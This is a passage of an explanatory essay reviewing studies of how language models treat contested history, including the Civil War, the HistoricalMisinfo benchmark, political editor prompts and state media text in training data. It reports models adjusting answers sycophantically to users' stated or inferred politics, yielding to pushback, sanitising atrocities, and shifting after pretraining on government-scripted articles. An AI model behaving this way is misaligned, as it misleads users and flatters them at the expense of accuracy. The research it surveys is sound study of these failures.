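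The same article also omits, less obviously, the Beards, Randall and Craven, whose work from the 1920s to the 1940s made slavery look less important. GPT-5-mini instead listed under the heading of revisionism Kenneth Stampp, Eric Foner and others who put slavery at the centre. This makes the present consensus look older and less contested than it is. So GPT-5-mini's omissions don't all lean in one political direction.

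Other errors have no political slant. Llama's main article on the war lists the nurse Clara Barton among the users of the Gatling gun and treats "Doughboy", a nickname for American infantrymen in the First World War, as a historical figure alongside Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson. Llama's second article places the siege of Petersburg, in Virginia, in the Atlanta Campaign. GPT-5-mini counted the New York draft riots as part of the North's mobilisation, though the rioters were protesting against the draft. The requirement to include several names in every sentence probably encourages such mistakes.

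Outright errors seem to be rare in GPT-5-mini's articles overall. Saeed and Razniewski took a random sample of them, had another language model extract up to ten claims from each, and compared the claims with Wikipedia wherever it covered the subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, while the other 30.5% could not be settled either way. This kind of check would find the mistake about Stuart if that sentence happened to be picked, but it would miss the omission of slavery from an article's account of the war's causes, because it only tests claims that the article makes.

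### Three editors, one model

Saeed and Razniewski also tested the effect of asking a model for a political slant. They chose two contested topics, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, and used ancient Babylon as a neutral control. Each model wrote about roughly 1,000 subjects per topic three times, as a left-leaning, a neutral and a conservative editor, which produced about 27,000 articles in all.

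Each editor was a short instruction in the system prompt. The left-leaning editor's instruction was to foreground "structural inequality and marginalized perspectives", the conservative editor's was to emphasize "institutional continuity, traditional values, and established social order", and the neutral editor's was to use an evidence-based style without advocacy. The model received this instruction when it drafted the headings, wrote the article, and decided which linked names deserved their own articles. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the website, points out that the instruction could therefore change which subjects the encyclopedia covered as well as how it described them.

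To compare the three editors, the researchers randomly chose thirty subjects that all three had covered for a given model and topic. They used a program to count how often each article used words from 24 lists, each intended to represent one way of framing a topic, and adjusted for the article's length. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences between two editors consistently went in the same direction across the thirty subjects.

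The researchers made 648 comparisons, one for each combination of three models, three topics, three pairs of editors and 24 word lists. At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of them would look significant by luck alone. The researchers therefore divided the threshold by 648, to about 0.00008, and 37 comparisons still passed. Even one would be unlikely to pass by chance, so the instructions clearly had an effect.

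On civil rights, the left-leaning editor used 4.6 more words per 1,000 from the progressive list than the conservative editor did, but that number comes from one model's thirty subjects. Across all three models, the averages were 4.1 and 2.8, a gap of 1.3, or roughly one extra word in an article of typical length. If those averages weight the models equally, the other two models combined can't have shown much of a gap.

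Accuracy hardly differed between editors. Saeed and Razniewski measured precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, not counting those it can't settle. Within any one model and topic, the precision of two editors never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. As with the two summaries of Sherman's march, checking the articles' claims would not have revealed which editor wrote which.

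The names in the articles come closer to showing that the models selected different facts. In articles on civil rights, Malcolm X, Bayard Rustin and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee appeared most often under the left-leaning editor, and Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress under the conservative one. When the editor changed, GPT-5-mini wrote almost entirely different section headings for the same subject, while Llama mostly kept its headings and changed the text beneath them.

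The experiment also included articles on the Civil War because the war is part of the background to the civil rights movement. GPT-5-mini wrote a left-leaning, a neutral and a conservative version of LLMpedia's *Civil War* article.

| Editor | Causes, in order | Outcome in the fact box | Where the article ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | "entrenched systems of chattel slavery", regional economies, constitutional disputes over sovereignty and bondage | Union victory, abolition, contested Reconstruction policies | present-day struggles for racial justice |
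| Neutral | slavery, states' rights, sectional power | Union victory, abolition, Reconstruction amendments | scholarship on the war's legacy for civil rights |
| Conservative | slavery, states' rights, economic differences | Union victory, preservation of the Union, abolition | national cohesion and constitutional order |

All three editors put slavery first, and they differ more in how they interpret the war's legacy. The pattern is similar in two other articles from the same experiment, the neutral and conservative versions of LLMpedia's *American Civil War*. The neutral version lists slavery, territorial expansion, states' rights and economic differences, while the conservative version lists slavery, territorial expansion and "constitutional interpretation".

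A conservative editor kept slavery first in the list of causes, even though GPT-5-mini twice left it out when given no political instruction. The editor probably kept it because the experiment told the model to concentrate on whatever connected each subject to the civil rights movement, which is hard to do for the Civil War without mentioning slavery. The encyclopedia's topic may therefore have influenced the account of the war's causes more than the editor's politics did.

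Both political editors rejected the Lost Cause too. The left-leaning version of LLMpedia's *Lost Cause of the Confederacy* describes it as a way of remembering the war that serves "to defend white supremacy", and has a whole section on the Black newspapers, churches and freedom schools that preserved a different memory. The conservative version has no such section. Near its end, it raises the question of how to balance "honoring regional traditions" against facing the realities of slavery and white supremacy. The article doesn't treat the Lost Cause as a sound explanation of secession, so this isn't false balance. The question is about how to weigh values, and a reader can accept every fact in the article and still think that the question gives tradition too much weight.

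### What word counts can and can't detect

The word lists are crude. The progressive list for civil rights includes "march" and "white", and the conservative list includes "dr", "king", "church" and "states". Because the program ignores capital letters, it counts the date "March 1965" as a progressive term, "Dr. King" as two conservative terms, and every mention of the United States as a conservative term. A separate list of progressive figures contains "davis", for the activist Angela Davis, so the program also counts each mention of Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, as a mention of a progressive figure.

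In the comparisons that passed the test, the neutral editor used 5.4 more progressive words per 1,000 than the conservative editor, and 5.5 more conservative words per 1,000 than the left-leaning one. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that neutral articles covered the subject more fully. That is possible, but the word lists may also explain the result. Lists that include the ordinary vocabulary of the civil rights movement would give high scores to any article that stayed on topic, whatever its slant.

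The results for the control topic, ancient Babylon, also show that not every significant shift is ideological. Among the larger shifts that the researchers report, seven are for civil rights and six are for Babylon. The Babylonian shifts concern myths, rulers and scholarly language, with no sign of modern politics, so the researchers are right that the political differences largely disappeared. But telling a model to write as a conservative or a progressive evidently changes its style and emphasis even when the topic isn't partisan.

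Judging the framing with public word lists instead of a language model does have the advantage that anyone can read the lists, object to a word and run the count again.

Omission is the more serious limitation, and Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge it. They measured whether evidence supports an article's claims, not whether the article is neutral or complete. They also warn that a model may be able to produce a fact that its article omits, as GPT-5-mini could with Early's name. To measure omission, someone would first have to decide what an article on the subject should contain. For the causes of the Civil War, most specialists would include slavery and the secession declarations, but they would probably disagree about what else to include.

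LLMpedia also has only one article per model for each title and editor, all from early 2026, so it can't show how much an account would change on a second attempt or with a newer model. People who ask a chatbot about the war also rarely ask for an encyclopedia article with dozens of links.

### Different models, different subjects

In the experiment with editors, the models started from the same list of subjects for each topic but soon began covering different ones. Saeed and Razniewski measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of subjects that both covered by the number that at least one covered. The overlap was 0.22 for civil rights, 0.19 for Babylon and 0.17 for Dutch colonisation. If two models had each covered 100 subjects, they would have shared about 36 at an overlap of 0.22 and about 29 at 0.17.

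Part of the low overlap comes from how LLMpedia grows. If one model links to a battle and another to a general, their next articles will differ, and so will the articles those lead to. But the overlap was just as low when the models wrote about the same subjects. On 1,000 subjects that all three had covered in the main encyclopedia, the names mentioned by any two models overlapped by only 0.19 to 0.21. The models also write different numbers of links, about 81 per article for Llama and 51 for DeepSeek. That difference alone would limit the overlap between those two to about 0.64, still three times the measured overlap.

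The low overlap is good evidence that models select facts differently, but it doesn't show which way any of them leans. One article might mention the battle of Shiloh and another the battle of Chattanooga, and neither choice would favour the Union or the Confederacy. Still, someone who consults one model sees only one of several quite different selections. Reading a second model's article is an easy way to notice a gap. For example, DeepSeek's article mentions the secession declarations, which makes their absence from GPT-5-mini's article obvious. Comparing articles won't help when they all leave out the same fact. The three models' main articles on the Lost Cause, for instance, all omit Jubal Early.

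## How models handle contested events in large tests

Ortu and colleagues wrote two short references in advance for each of the 500 contested events in their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo. The factual reference summarises what mainstream scholars accept, and the revisionist reference summarises a documented distortion that a government or movement has promoted. For the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, the factual reference describes a large Chinese offensive across the border, while the revisionist one describes a successful "self-defensive counterattack".

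The events come from 45 countries and regions, but seven of these account for 84% of the events, led by China (100 events), Russia and the Soviet Union (76), and Germany (75). More than half date from the Cold War. The stated focus is the 20th and 21st centuries, although twelve events are older, and only two events concern the United States. The dataset therefore can't show how models treat the American Civil War, but its method would suit the subject. The secession declarations could serve as the factual reference, and Mildred Rutherford's advice on textbooks could serve as the revisionist one.

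The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 language model write eleven kinds of request about each event. Some sought information through a plain question, a fact check or a record with fields for dates and casualties. Others asked for a textbook chapter, a newspaper article, a museum label, a commemorative speech or a social media post. The rest asked for a policy brief, a corrected newspaper draft, or paragraphs for and against a disputed claim. Five models each answered all 5,500 requests once.

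Three language models then judged each answer by reading it alongside both references. The judges were Gemma 3 again, GPT-5-nano, and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each passed or failed the answer, and the majority decided. Failed answers also received a score: 1 for presenting the distortion as the truth, 2 for sanitising the event, 3 for giving false balance, and 4 for admitting the main facts but hedging or making small errors.

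### More omission than denial

The table shows the share of answers that failed by majority vote.

| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini (xAI) | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 31.6% | 96.9% |

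In response to neutral requests, the models seldom endorsed the distorted account outright. Only 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers and 4.2% of Mistral-7B's did so. Of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers, 54.5% sanitised the event and 28.5% presented a false balance. Ortu and colleagues illustrate sanitised wording with the phrases "population displacement during conflict" for a genocide and "agricultural difficulties" for a state-made famine.

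Those percentages are shares of the failures, so they make sanitisation look more common than it was. Multiplying 54.5% by GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate of 11.54% gives about 6% of all its answers. The paper doesn't make clear, however, whether the scores cover only the answers that a majority of judges failed or every answer that any judge failed. If they cover every such answer, the right multiplier is the average of the three judges' failure rates, 17.9%, and the result is nearer 10%. On either reading, GPT-4.1-mini endorsed a distortion in roughly one answer in a thousand. Mistral-7B sanitised about one answer in seven.

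Grok-3-mini's failures were more often falsely balanced than sanitised, although Ortu and colleagues call sanitisation the dominant failure in all five models. In their data, false balance accounted for 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's failures. Sanitisation and false balance together accounted for at most 86.3% of any model's failures, so sanitisation accounted for at most 41.6% of Grok-3-mini's.

The failure rates also include some answers that a reader might not call distorted. The paper describes the pass-or-fail step as judging whether an answer is closer to the factual reference, but the judges' instructions also required an answer to reject the distortion and use language that matched the gravity of the event. These stricter instructions probably explain why the judges failed some answers and then scored them as mostly factual, including a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures.

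Other failures may have little to do with ideology. One request was for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, but it didn't name the Kyshtym disaster. The model wrote about a dam breach it had apparently made up. This is a serious error, but it doesn't repeat the Soviet version of events, and the four-point scale has no score for invented events.

However, the design may have made the neutral requests too easy. Gemma wrote them with access to the factual reference and instructions to reflect the mainstream consensus. For example, a request for a speech in memory of a massacre's victims already implies that the massacre happened.

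### Obscure events and short formats

The failure rate was 38% for the fifty events in Guinea, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models learn less about places with little documentation in English. If so, some answers about Guinea were probably vague because the model knew little, and a vague answer about a purge looks much like a sanitised one. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities and likewise found that performance was much lower on global subjects than on Western ones. Performance was also lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, which is a reason to prefer tests like HistoricalMisinfo that make models write.

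The rates for most other countries are based on too few events to mean much. Iran has the highest rate, 53%, but it comes from a single event. The United States has a rate of 2.7%, or three failed answers out of 110.

The kind of request also mattered. Models failed most often on social media posts, museum labels, debate paragraphs and commemorative speeches, and least often on fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Length explains part of the difference, since a textbook chapter has at least 700 words in which to mention the dead and a social media post has only 280 characters.

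Length can't be the whole explanation, because the speeches and the newspaper articles were about equally long and only the speeches were among the worst. A speaker at a ceremony usually wants to honour someone, which leaves less room for blame. The structured record is short but has a field for casualties, so a model filling it in has to give the number that a sanitised account would leave out. Someone asking a model about Sherman's march could likewise ask separately for deaths, property destroyed and people freed.

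The debate paragraphs are harder to interpret because the requests asked for arguments on both sides, yet the judges had to fail any answer that didn't leave readers believing the factual version. A model that wrote only two equally strong paragraphs would have done what the user asked and still failed.

### How reliable the judges are

The three judges agreed 78% of the time on whether an answer passed or failed. Because most answers pass, the judges would often agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.66, which is respectable. The judges gave the same score on the four-point scale only 59% of the time, and the corresponding measure was between 0.31 and 0.35. The finding that many answers fail is therefore more reliable than the finding that sanitisation is more common than false balance.

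Some judges were much stricter than others. The Qwen judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers, while the Gemma judge failed 28%. The choice of judge also changed how the models compared on requests for the distorted version. Two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the most resistant of the five models, while Gemma rated them the least resistant. This contradicts Ortu and colleagues' claim that the choice of judge affects the absolute scores but not the comparison between models. The claim broadly holds for neutral requests, where Mistral-7B always came last and Grok-3-mini first.

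At least there is no obvious favouritism. The Qwen judge failed more answers from Alibaba's own Qwen3-32B than from GPT-4.1-mini.

To check the judges against people, the researchers gave 30 answers to five graduate students in language technology. The judges' majority matched the students' majority 86.2% of the time, which would be 25 answers out of 29. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 95%. The judges and the students disagreed on about one answer in seven, which is more than the share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers that failed. If most of those disagreements are the judges' mistakes, and the mistakes are mostly in the same direction, the measured failure rates of the better models could be far from the true rates.

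The paper also reports that the judges matched the students better than the students matched one another (0.72 against 0.56 on Gwet's measure). This comparison somewhat favors the judges, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks and a single student's answers don't have that advantage. The students also worked from the same two references and much the same instructions as the judges, so the agreement shows that the judges applied the rules roughly as people would, but not whether the references are good history.

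No professional historians helped write the references or score the answers, and most of the sources were in English or from Western scholarship. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their own choice of what counts as the core of an event affects every score. A specialist could have caught the inconsistency in one of their sample entries, where the title dates Guinea's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 but the factual reference gives 1968 as the start.

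The test is also limited because it looks for slant in only one direction. Judges must penalise an answer that understates an atrocity but accept casualty figures that are too high, provided they reflect how severe the event was. An answer that doubled the death toll of a famine could pass. This makes sense for detecting denial, but a study of ideological bias would also need to count exaggeration, which has its own political uses.

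### When the user asks for the distorted version

For the second half of the test, Gemma rewrote the requests as if they came from users with strong convictions, who might ask for a patriotic account or for help defending a country against "false accusations". Ortu and colleagues call the resulting failure rates a systemic failure of robustness. They say that current training does not teach models to recognise and resist instructions that lead to inaccurate history.

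People often have good reasons to ask for one side's case. A student may have been assigned the Confederate side in a classroom debate. A novelist may need a speech for Jubal Early, and a teacher may want a sample of Lost Cause writing for pupils to critique. A model that refused these requests, or inserted corrections into Early's speech, would be less useful without making anyone better informed.

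The strength of the objection depends on who will read the text and what they will think it is. The student, the novelist and the teacher know they are getting one side, but visitors reading a museum label don't, because they never saw the request. A fact check supports the researchers most clearly, because anyone who requests one is asking for a verdict on the evidence, however loaded the wording.

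The published results can't separate these cases. The rates for one-sided requests combine all eleven formats, so debate speeches count the same as fact checks. The rates also come from the pass-or-fail step alone. The four-point scale distinguishes an answer that presents the distortion as fact from one that attributes it to its supporters, but the paper doesn't give that breakdown for these requests. Still, these five models seldom refused a one-sided request or corrected its premise firmly enough to pass.

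Many people would want a model to refuse requests for Holocaust denial, whatever the purpose. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, took this view in its test of six chatbots. According to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*, researchers asked the models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and supply talking points for it, and gave higher marks to those that refused and explained why. Overall scores ranged from 80 for Claude to 21 for Grok. ADL (2026) reports that these scores cover 37 subjects and more than 25,000 conversations, so they don't show how each model handled that one request. The ADL's standard would be hard to apply to a question such as whether politicians could have prevented the Civil War, because both sides have real evidence.

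Newer models may also resist better than the five that Ortu and colleagues tested, none of which was large. In 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language tested sixty models on Russian propaganda with 75 questions in three languages. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) lists the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, the history of NATO and the present status of Crimea among the subjects. The institute wrote some neutral questions, some with false assumptions, and some designed to draw out misinformation. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, apparently out of 100, and Mistral's models, including a recent one, finished in the bottom third.

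Anthropic's models ranked highest, but the judge was also an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5. Specialists from Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that counters propaganda, checked its scoring, which reduces the concern about favouritism but doesn't remove it. Mistral's poor results are more convincing because they appeared in two tests with different judges and questions.

Loaded wording can also influence which sources a chatbot uses. In a current affairs study reported by The Insider, chatbots cited outlets tied to the Russian state or its misinformation campaigns in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones. This increase is harder to defend as serving the user, because a person who asks a slanted question has not necessarily asked for slanted sources.

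### Telling an event through someone else's eyes

A user can also ask for a point of view by naming a speaker. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe each of 197 events from 2000 to 2025 in the voices of someone directly affected and someone more distant, such as an official or campaigner. GPT-4o proposed the pairs of speakers and the researchers revised them. For the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end federal protection for abortion, the speakers were a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate.

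To test whether GPT-4o caricatured these people, the researchers also collected descriptions of each event with no speaker, and statements from each speaker with no event. A program converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far each retelling leaned towards the speaker's typical language and away from the event's. The average was 0.46 for people directly affected, such as survivors, and 0.38 for others, such as officials, which means that GPT-4o caricatured the people directly affected more.

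The evidence doesn't establish that this is caricature. There were no accounts by real survivors or officials to compare with, and people who have just escaped a collapsing mine probably talk about themselves more than a government spokesman does. Lamia and colleagues accept that their measure may count an expressive style as exaggeration.

The researchers also used a language model to estimate the probability that each pair of accounts contradicted each other. The estimates averaged only 7% but reached 83%, and were highest for military, political and moral disputes. In 2003 the governor of Illinois commuted the death sentences of 167 prisoners. Writing as a victim's relative, GPT-4o said that this felt as if justice had been erased, but writing as a campaigner, it called the decision an act of moral courage. Like the two accounts of Sherman's march, these differ over which harm matters,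 not over what the governor did, so a high contradiction score doesn't mean that one of them is false.

The paper's test of whether this average is above zero adds little, because a probability can't be negative. The few pairs with very high scores are more informative.

The directly affected speakers also used the passive voice slightly more often on average, although they used it less for many events. The passive lets a speaker leave out who did something, so it is often used to sanitise events. In one example, a North Korean officer played by GPT-4o said that a missile test "was carried out with precision", without saying by whom. The survivor of an Afghan mine collapse spoke in the active voice about losing friends and escaping through a tunnel.

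The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe the trends in these models as comparable to GPT-4o's or weaker, but the averages they report suggest stronger ones. The gap in exaggeration between the two kinds of speaker was larger for both models than for GPT-4o, and the average contradiction score was 17% for Claude and 12% for Gemini. None of GPT-4o's accounts became noticeably more toxic when the speaker changed, so a filter for offensive language would not have caught these differences. An accuracy check might also miss them, since Saeed and Razniewski found that assigning a political editor changed emphasis far more than correctness.

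### When the user only mentions their politics

Most people who ask about the Civil War don't request a Confederate account, but they may reveal something about themselves. Models are known to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two possible causes of a shift in a model's answers, the user's stated opinion and the user's political identity. Its experiment tests all four combinations of including or omitting each. A model that shifts towards a stated opinion is agreeing with something in the prompt, while one that shifts in response to identity alone is relying on a stereotype of what such a person thinks. The paper concludes that a model's political stance depends on what users disclose and is not a fixed trait.

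*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares how models answer the same political questions when the user gives no identity, identifies as a progressive Democrat or identifies as a conservative Republican. It argues that a model may infer who is asking even when the user doesn't say, and adjust its answers much as people do with an interviewer. Part of what looks like latent bias could then be sycophancy toward a presumed researcher, which would make a model's default slant harder to measure.

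Both experiments used questions about present-day politics. If researchers repeated them with "What caused the Civil War?", party would be a poor guide to what the user believes, because most Republicans and most Democrats named slavery in YouGov's 2023 poll. A model that offered Republicans a states' rights explanation would misread the evidence and also misjudge what most Republicans believe.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when a user disputes their answer. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models kept to their claims 25 to 28 percentage points more often than average, while Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among those that gave way most. More advanced models were not consistently firmer, which suggests that the difference comes from how developers train them. Firmness is only useful when the claim is right. A reader would want a model to maintain that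 slavery was the reason for secession, but to retract a claim that J. E. B. Stuart was among the veterans who promoted the Lost Cause.

### Agreement between models, and with specialists

Agreement among models from competing companies does not necessarily confirm their account. Five models in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) scored the actions of four recent US administrations, and all five ranked the administrations in the same order. Obama had the highest average score (+2.65), followed by Biden (+2.04), Trump's first administration (−0.67) and his second (−2.95). The range of the models' scores for each administration did not overlap with the range for any other.

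The models are impressively consistent, but their agreement lacks the authority of a historical consensus because they did not check one another's sources. Models trained on similar web pages may agree because they share a source, just as several newspapers can carry the same wire story. Their answers would be equally consistent whether they reflected the evidence well or repeated the same slant.

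Models agree less on more detailed questions. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had four models score the strength of the state and of society in several countries, period by period, from 0 to 10. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to measure their agreement on changes over time. The overall figures were 0.68 for the state and 0.70 for society, just high enough for what researchers usually consider tentative conclusions. The lowest figure was 0.47, for American society. A lack of information is unlikely to explain it, since the United States is probably among the best-documented countries in the training text.

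Whether scholars have settled a question seems to matter more. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that answers were almost unanimous about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania but diverged on matters of national pride, such as the population history of Transylvania, partly depending on the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports that models also differed widely over who deserves credit for inventions that several nations claim, and takes this variation as a sign that developers could change the behaviour.

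A single model's answers on the same topic can vary. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what earlier chatbots wrote about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine and found that ChatGPT added moral commentary to about half of its answers on a topic. HistoricalMisinfo collected only one answer per request, so it can't show how often a second attempt would have passed after the first one failed.

Comparisons with specialists are rarer and mostly concern skill. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared leading models with about twenty history professors and doctoral students on material from China's imperial examinations. The models did about as well as the historians at historical reasoning and writing policy essays, but much worse than historians who could consult reference works at explaining terms and answering factual questions. This is a reason to have historians check what models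 write, and perhaps to doubt an LLM judge told that it is an expert historian. It doesn't show whether models and historians would give the same account of a disputed event.

When sources conflict, a model's habit of settling on one answer can be a fault. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) had a model summarise conflicting claims from Romanian and Turkish articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462, near Târgoviște in what is now Romania. With an ordinary instruction, the model often picked one side, for instance on whether the attack had succeeded, and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to preserve the conflict, it attributed each claim to its source and scored 1.00. The same instruction would work badly for the causes of secession, because the model would present the secession declarations and Rutherford's guide as two equal traditions, which is false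 balance.

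## What the training text contributes

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Nobody marks which passages are true, so the model's first account of the past is a kind of average of what people wrote, weighted by how often they wrote it and how often others copied it.

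### How repetition becomes a default

Suppose 100 passages in the training text contain the words "The South seceded to protect", and 60 continue with "slavery" and 40 with "states' rights". If a model gives "slavery" a probability of *p* and "states' rights" a probability of 1 − *p*, its average penalty in training is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log (1 − *p*). This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

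The answers also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how the trained model picks among likely words. At temperature 1, it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, so 60 answers in 100 would name slavery. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the number to 69. At 0, it always picks the most likely word, so all 100 answers would name slavery. The minority account then disappears, although two-fifths of the passages supported it and nobody decided to remove it. If the proportions were reversed, the answers would leave out slavery instead.

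Language models learn that the same sentence tends to continue differently in a veterans' magazine from 1907 than in a university textbook from 2007. The language and style of a question therefore affect which part of the training text most influences the answer.

The average also does not reflect how many people hold a view or how well they know the subject. A historian's monograph behind a paywall may be missing from the training text, while a press release counts again for every website that reprints it. Developers usually delete exact duplicates, but lightly edited copies can survive. A model may memorise a phrase word for word if it appears often enough.

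### Voices that never reach the training text

Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so slaveholders left far more letters and diaries than the people they enslaved. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people talk with a model trained on old text, warns that the historical record has similar gaps for everyday speech and marginalised people. Archiving and digitisation can widen these gaps, because archives lose some papers, libraries scan only part of what they hold, and the software that turns page images into text makes more mistakes on worn or badly printed pages.

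Developers then discard much of what remains. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives an unusually exact account of what was lost from a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The collection lacks the newspapers held by Poland's national library, which has the best of the period's press, because the library's server refused requests for the text in the summer of 2026. Kocur's cleaning program also dropped longer lines with too few words made up of letters. These were about a tenth of all lines but contained 52% of the digits, so the collection lost many tables and price lists. A similar rule applied to American records would remove many estate inventories, which are sometimes the only documents that give an enslaved person's name.

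The dates the training text covers also matter. In 1936–38 the Federal Writers' Project, a government employment scheme, interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved. A model whose training text stops in 1930 has none of those interviews. Later training could teach it to mention that enslaved people had their own views of the war, but it couldn't supply what they said.

### News that a government wrote

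A government can fill the web with its own text and so influence a model that it neither owns nor regulates. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this in six studies, most of them about China. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the articles that Chinese newspapers print. The researchers collected 530,694 of these scripted articles, along with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

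They then searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, by looking for documents that shared many five-word sequences with the articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was 3% to 24% for documents that named political leaders and institutions, depending on the name, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have removed only a small part of the material.

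The researchers also report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts any page that reuses official wording, but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers searched for reused Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of their models for traces of the same material. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often it produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which is at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official phrases were also harder to predict than the ordinary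 ones, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. The result is good evidence that this text was in the models' training data, though a model can memorise a phrase without its other answers changing.

To test whether the text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained some versions on government-scripted news articles, and others on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic and date, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then had the same post-training in English, so any differences between them must come from the added text. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text.

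After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model's answer looked more favourable to the Chinese government than the unaltered model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the added text had no effect. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the unaltered model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

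The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, and they caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents have more influence. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to counterbalance the articles. The experiment does establish that pretraining text can shift a model's answers while post-training stays the same. It doesn't measure how much of the slant in a commercial model arises this way, and Ceron and colleagues' results suggest a different answer to that question than Bladon and Bent's.

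### The same question in two languages

The scripted articles changed Llama 2's answers most in Chinese. They also changed its answers more in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in Spanish or Russian. If similar text shaped the commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

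A larger test with language models as judges gave similar results, and the bigger model from each company had the wider gap. The Chinese question produced the more favourable answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. So a more capable model isn't necessarily less affected by its training text.

The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked. The researchers took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public set of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also found that when Chinese-speaking users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of the requests were for text to use in school essays or at work, and 30% were for information or opinions. Some of the slanted text will therefore reach teachers and colleagues as well as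 the users themselves.

To address the possibility that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of the Publicity Department's influence, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Questions in the local language drew more favourable answers than English ones where the press was less free, but where it was freest the difference was small or slightly negative. National pride alone would not explain this pattern, because it should make answers in Danish about Denmark as favourable as answers in Turkmen about Turkmenistan.

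This is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Denmark in many other ways. Models may write more blandly in languages they know poorly, for example, and a bland answer about a dictator looks like a favourable one. The researchers partly rule this out by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear in those answers, so it isn't explained by a general tendency to write favourably in languages such as Turkmen.

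### Newer models

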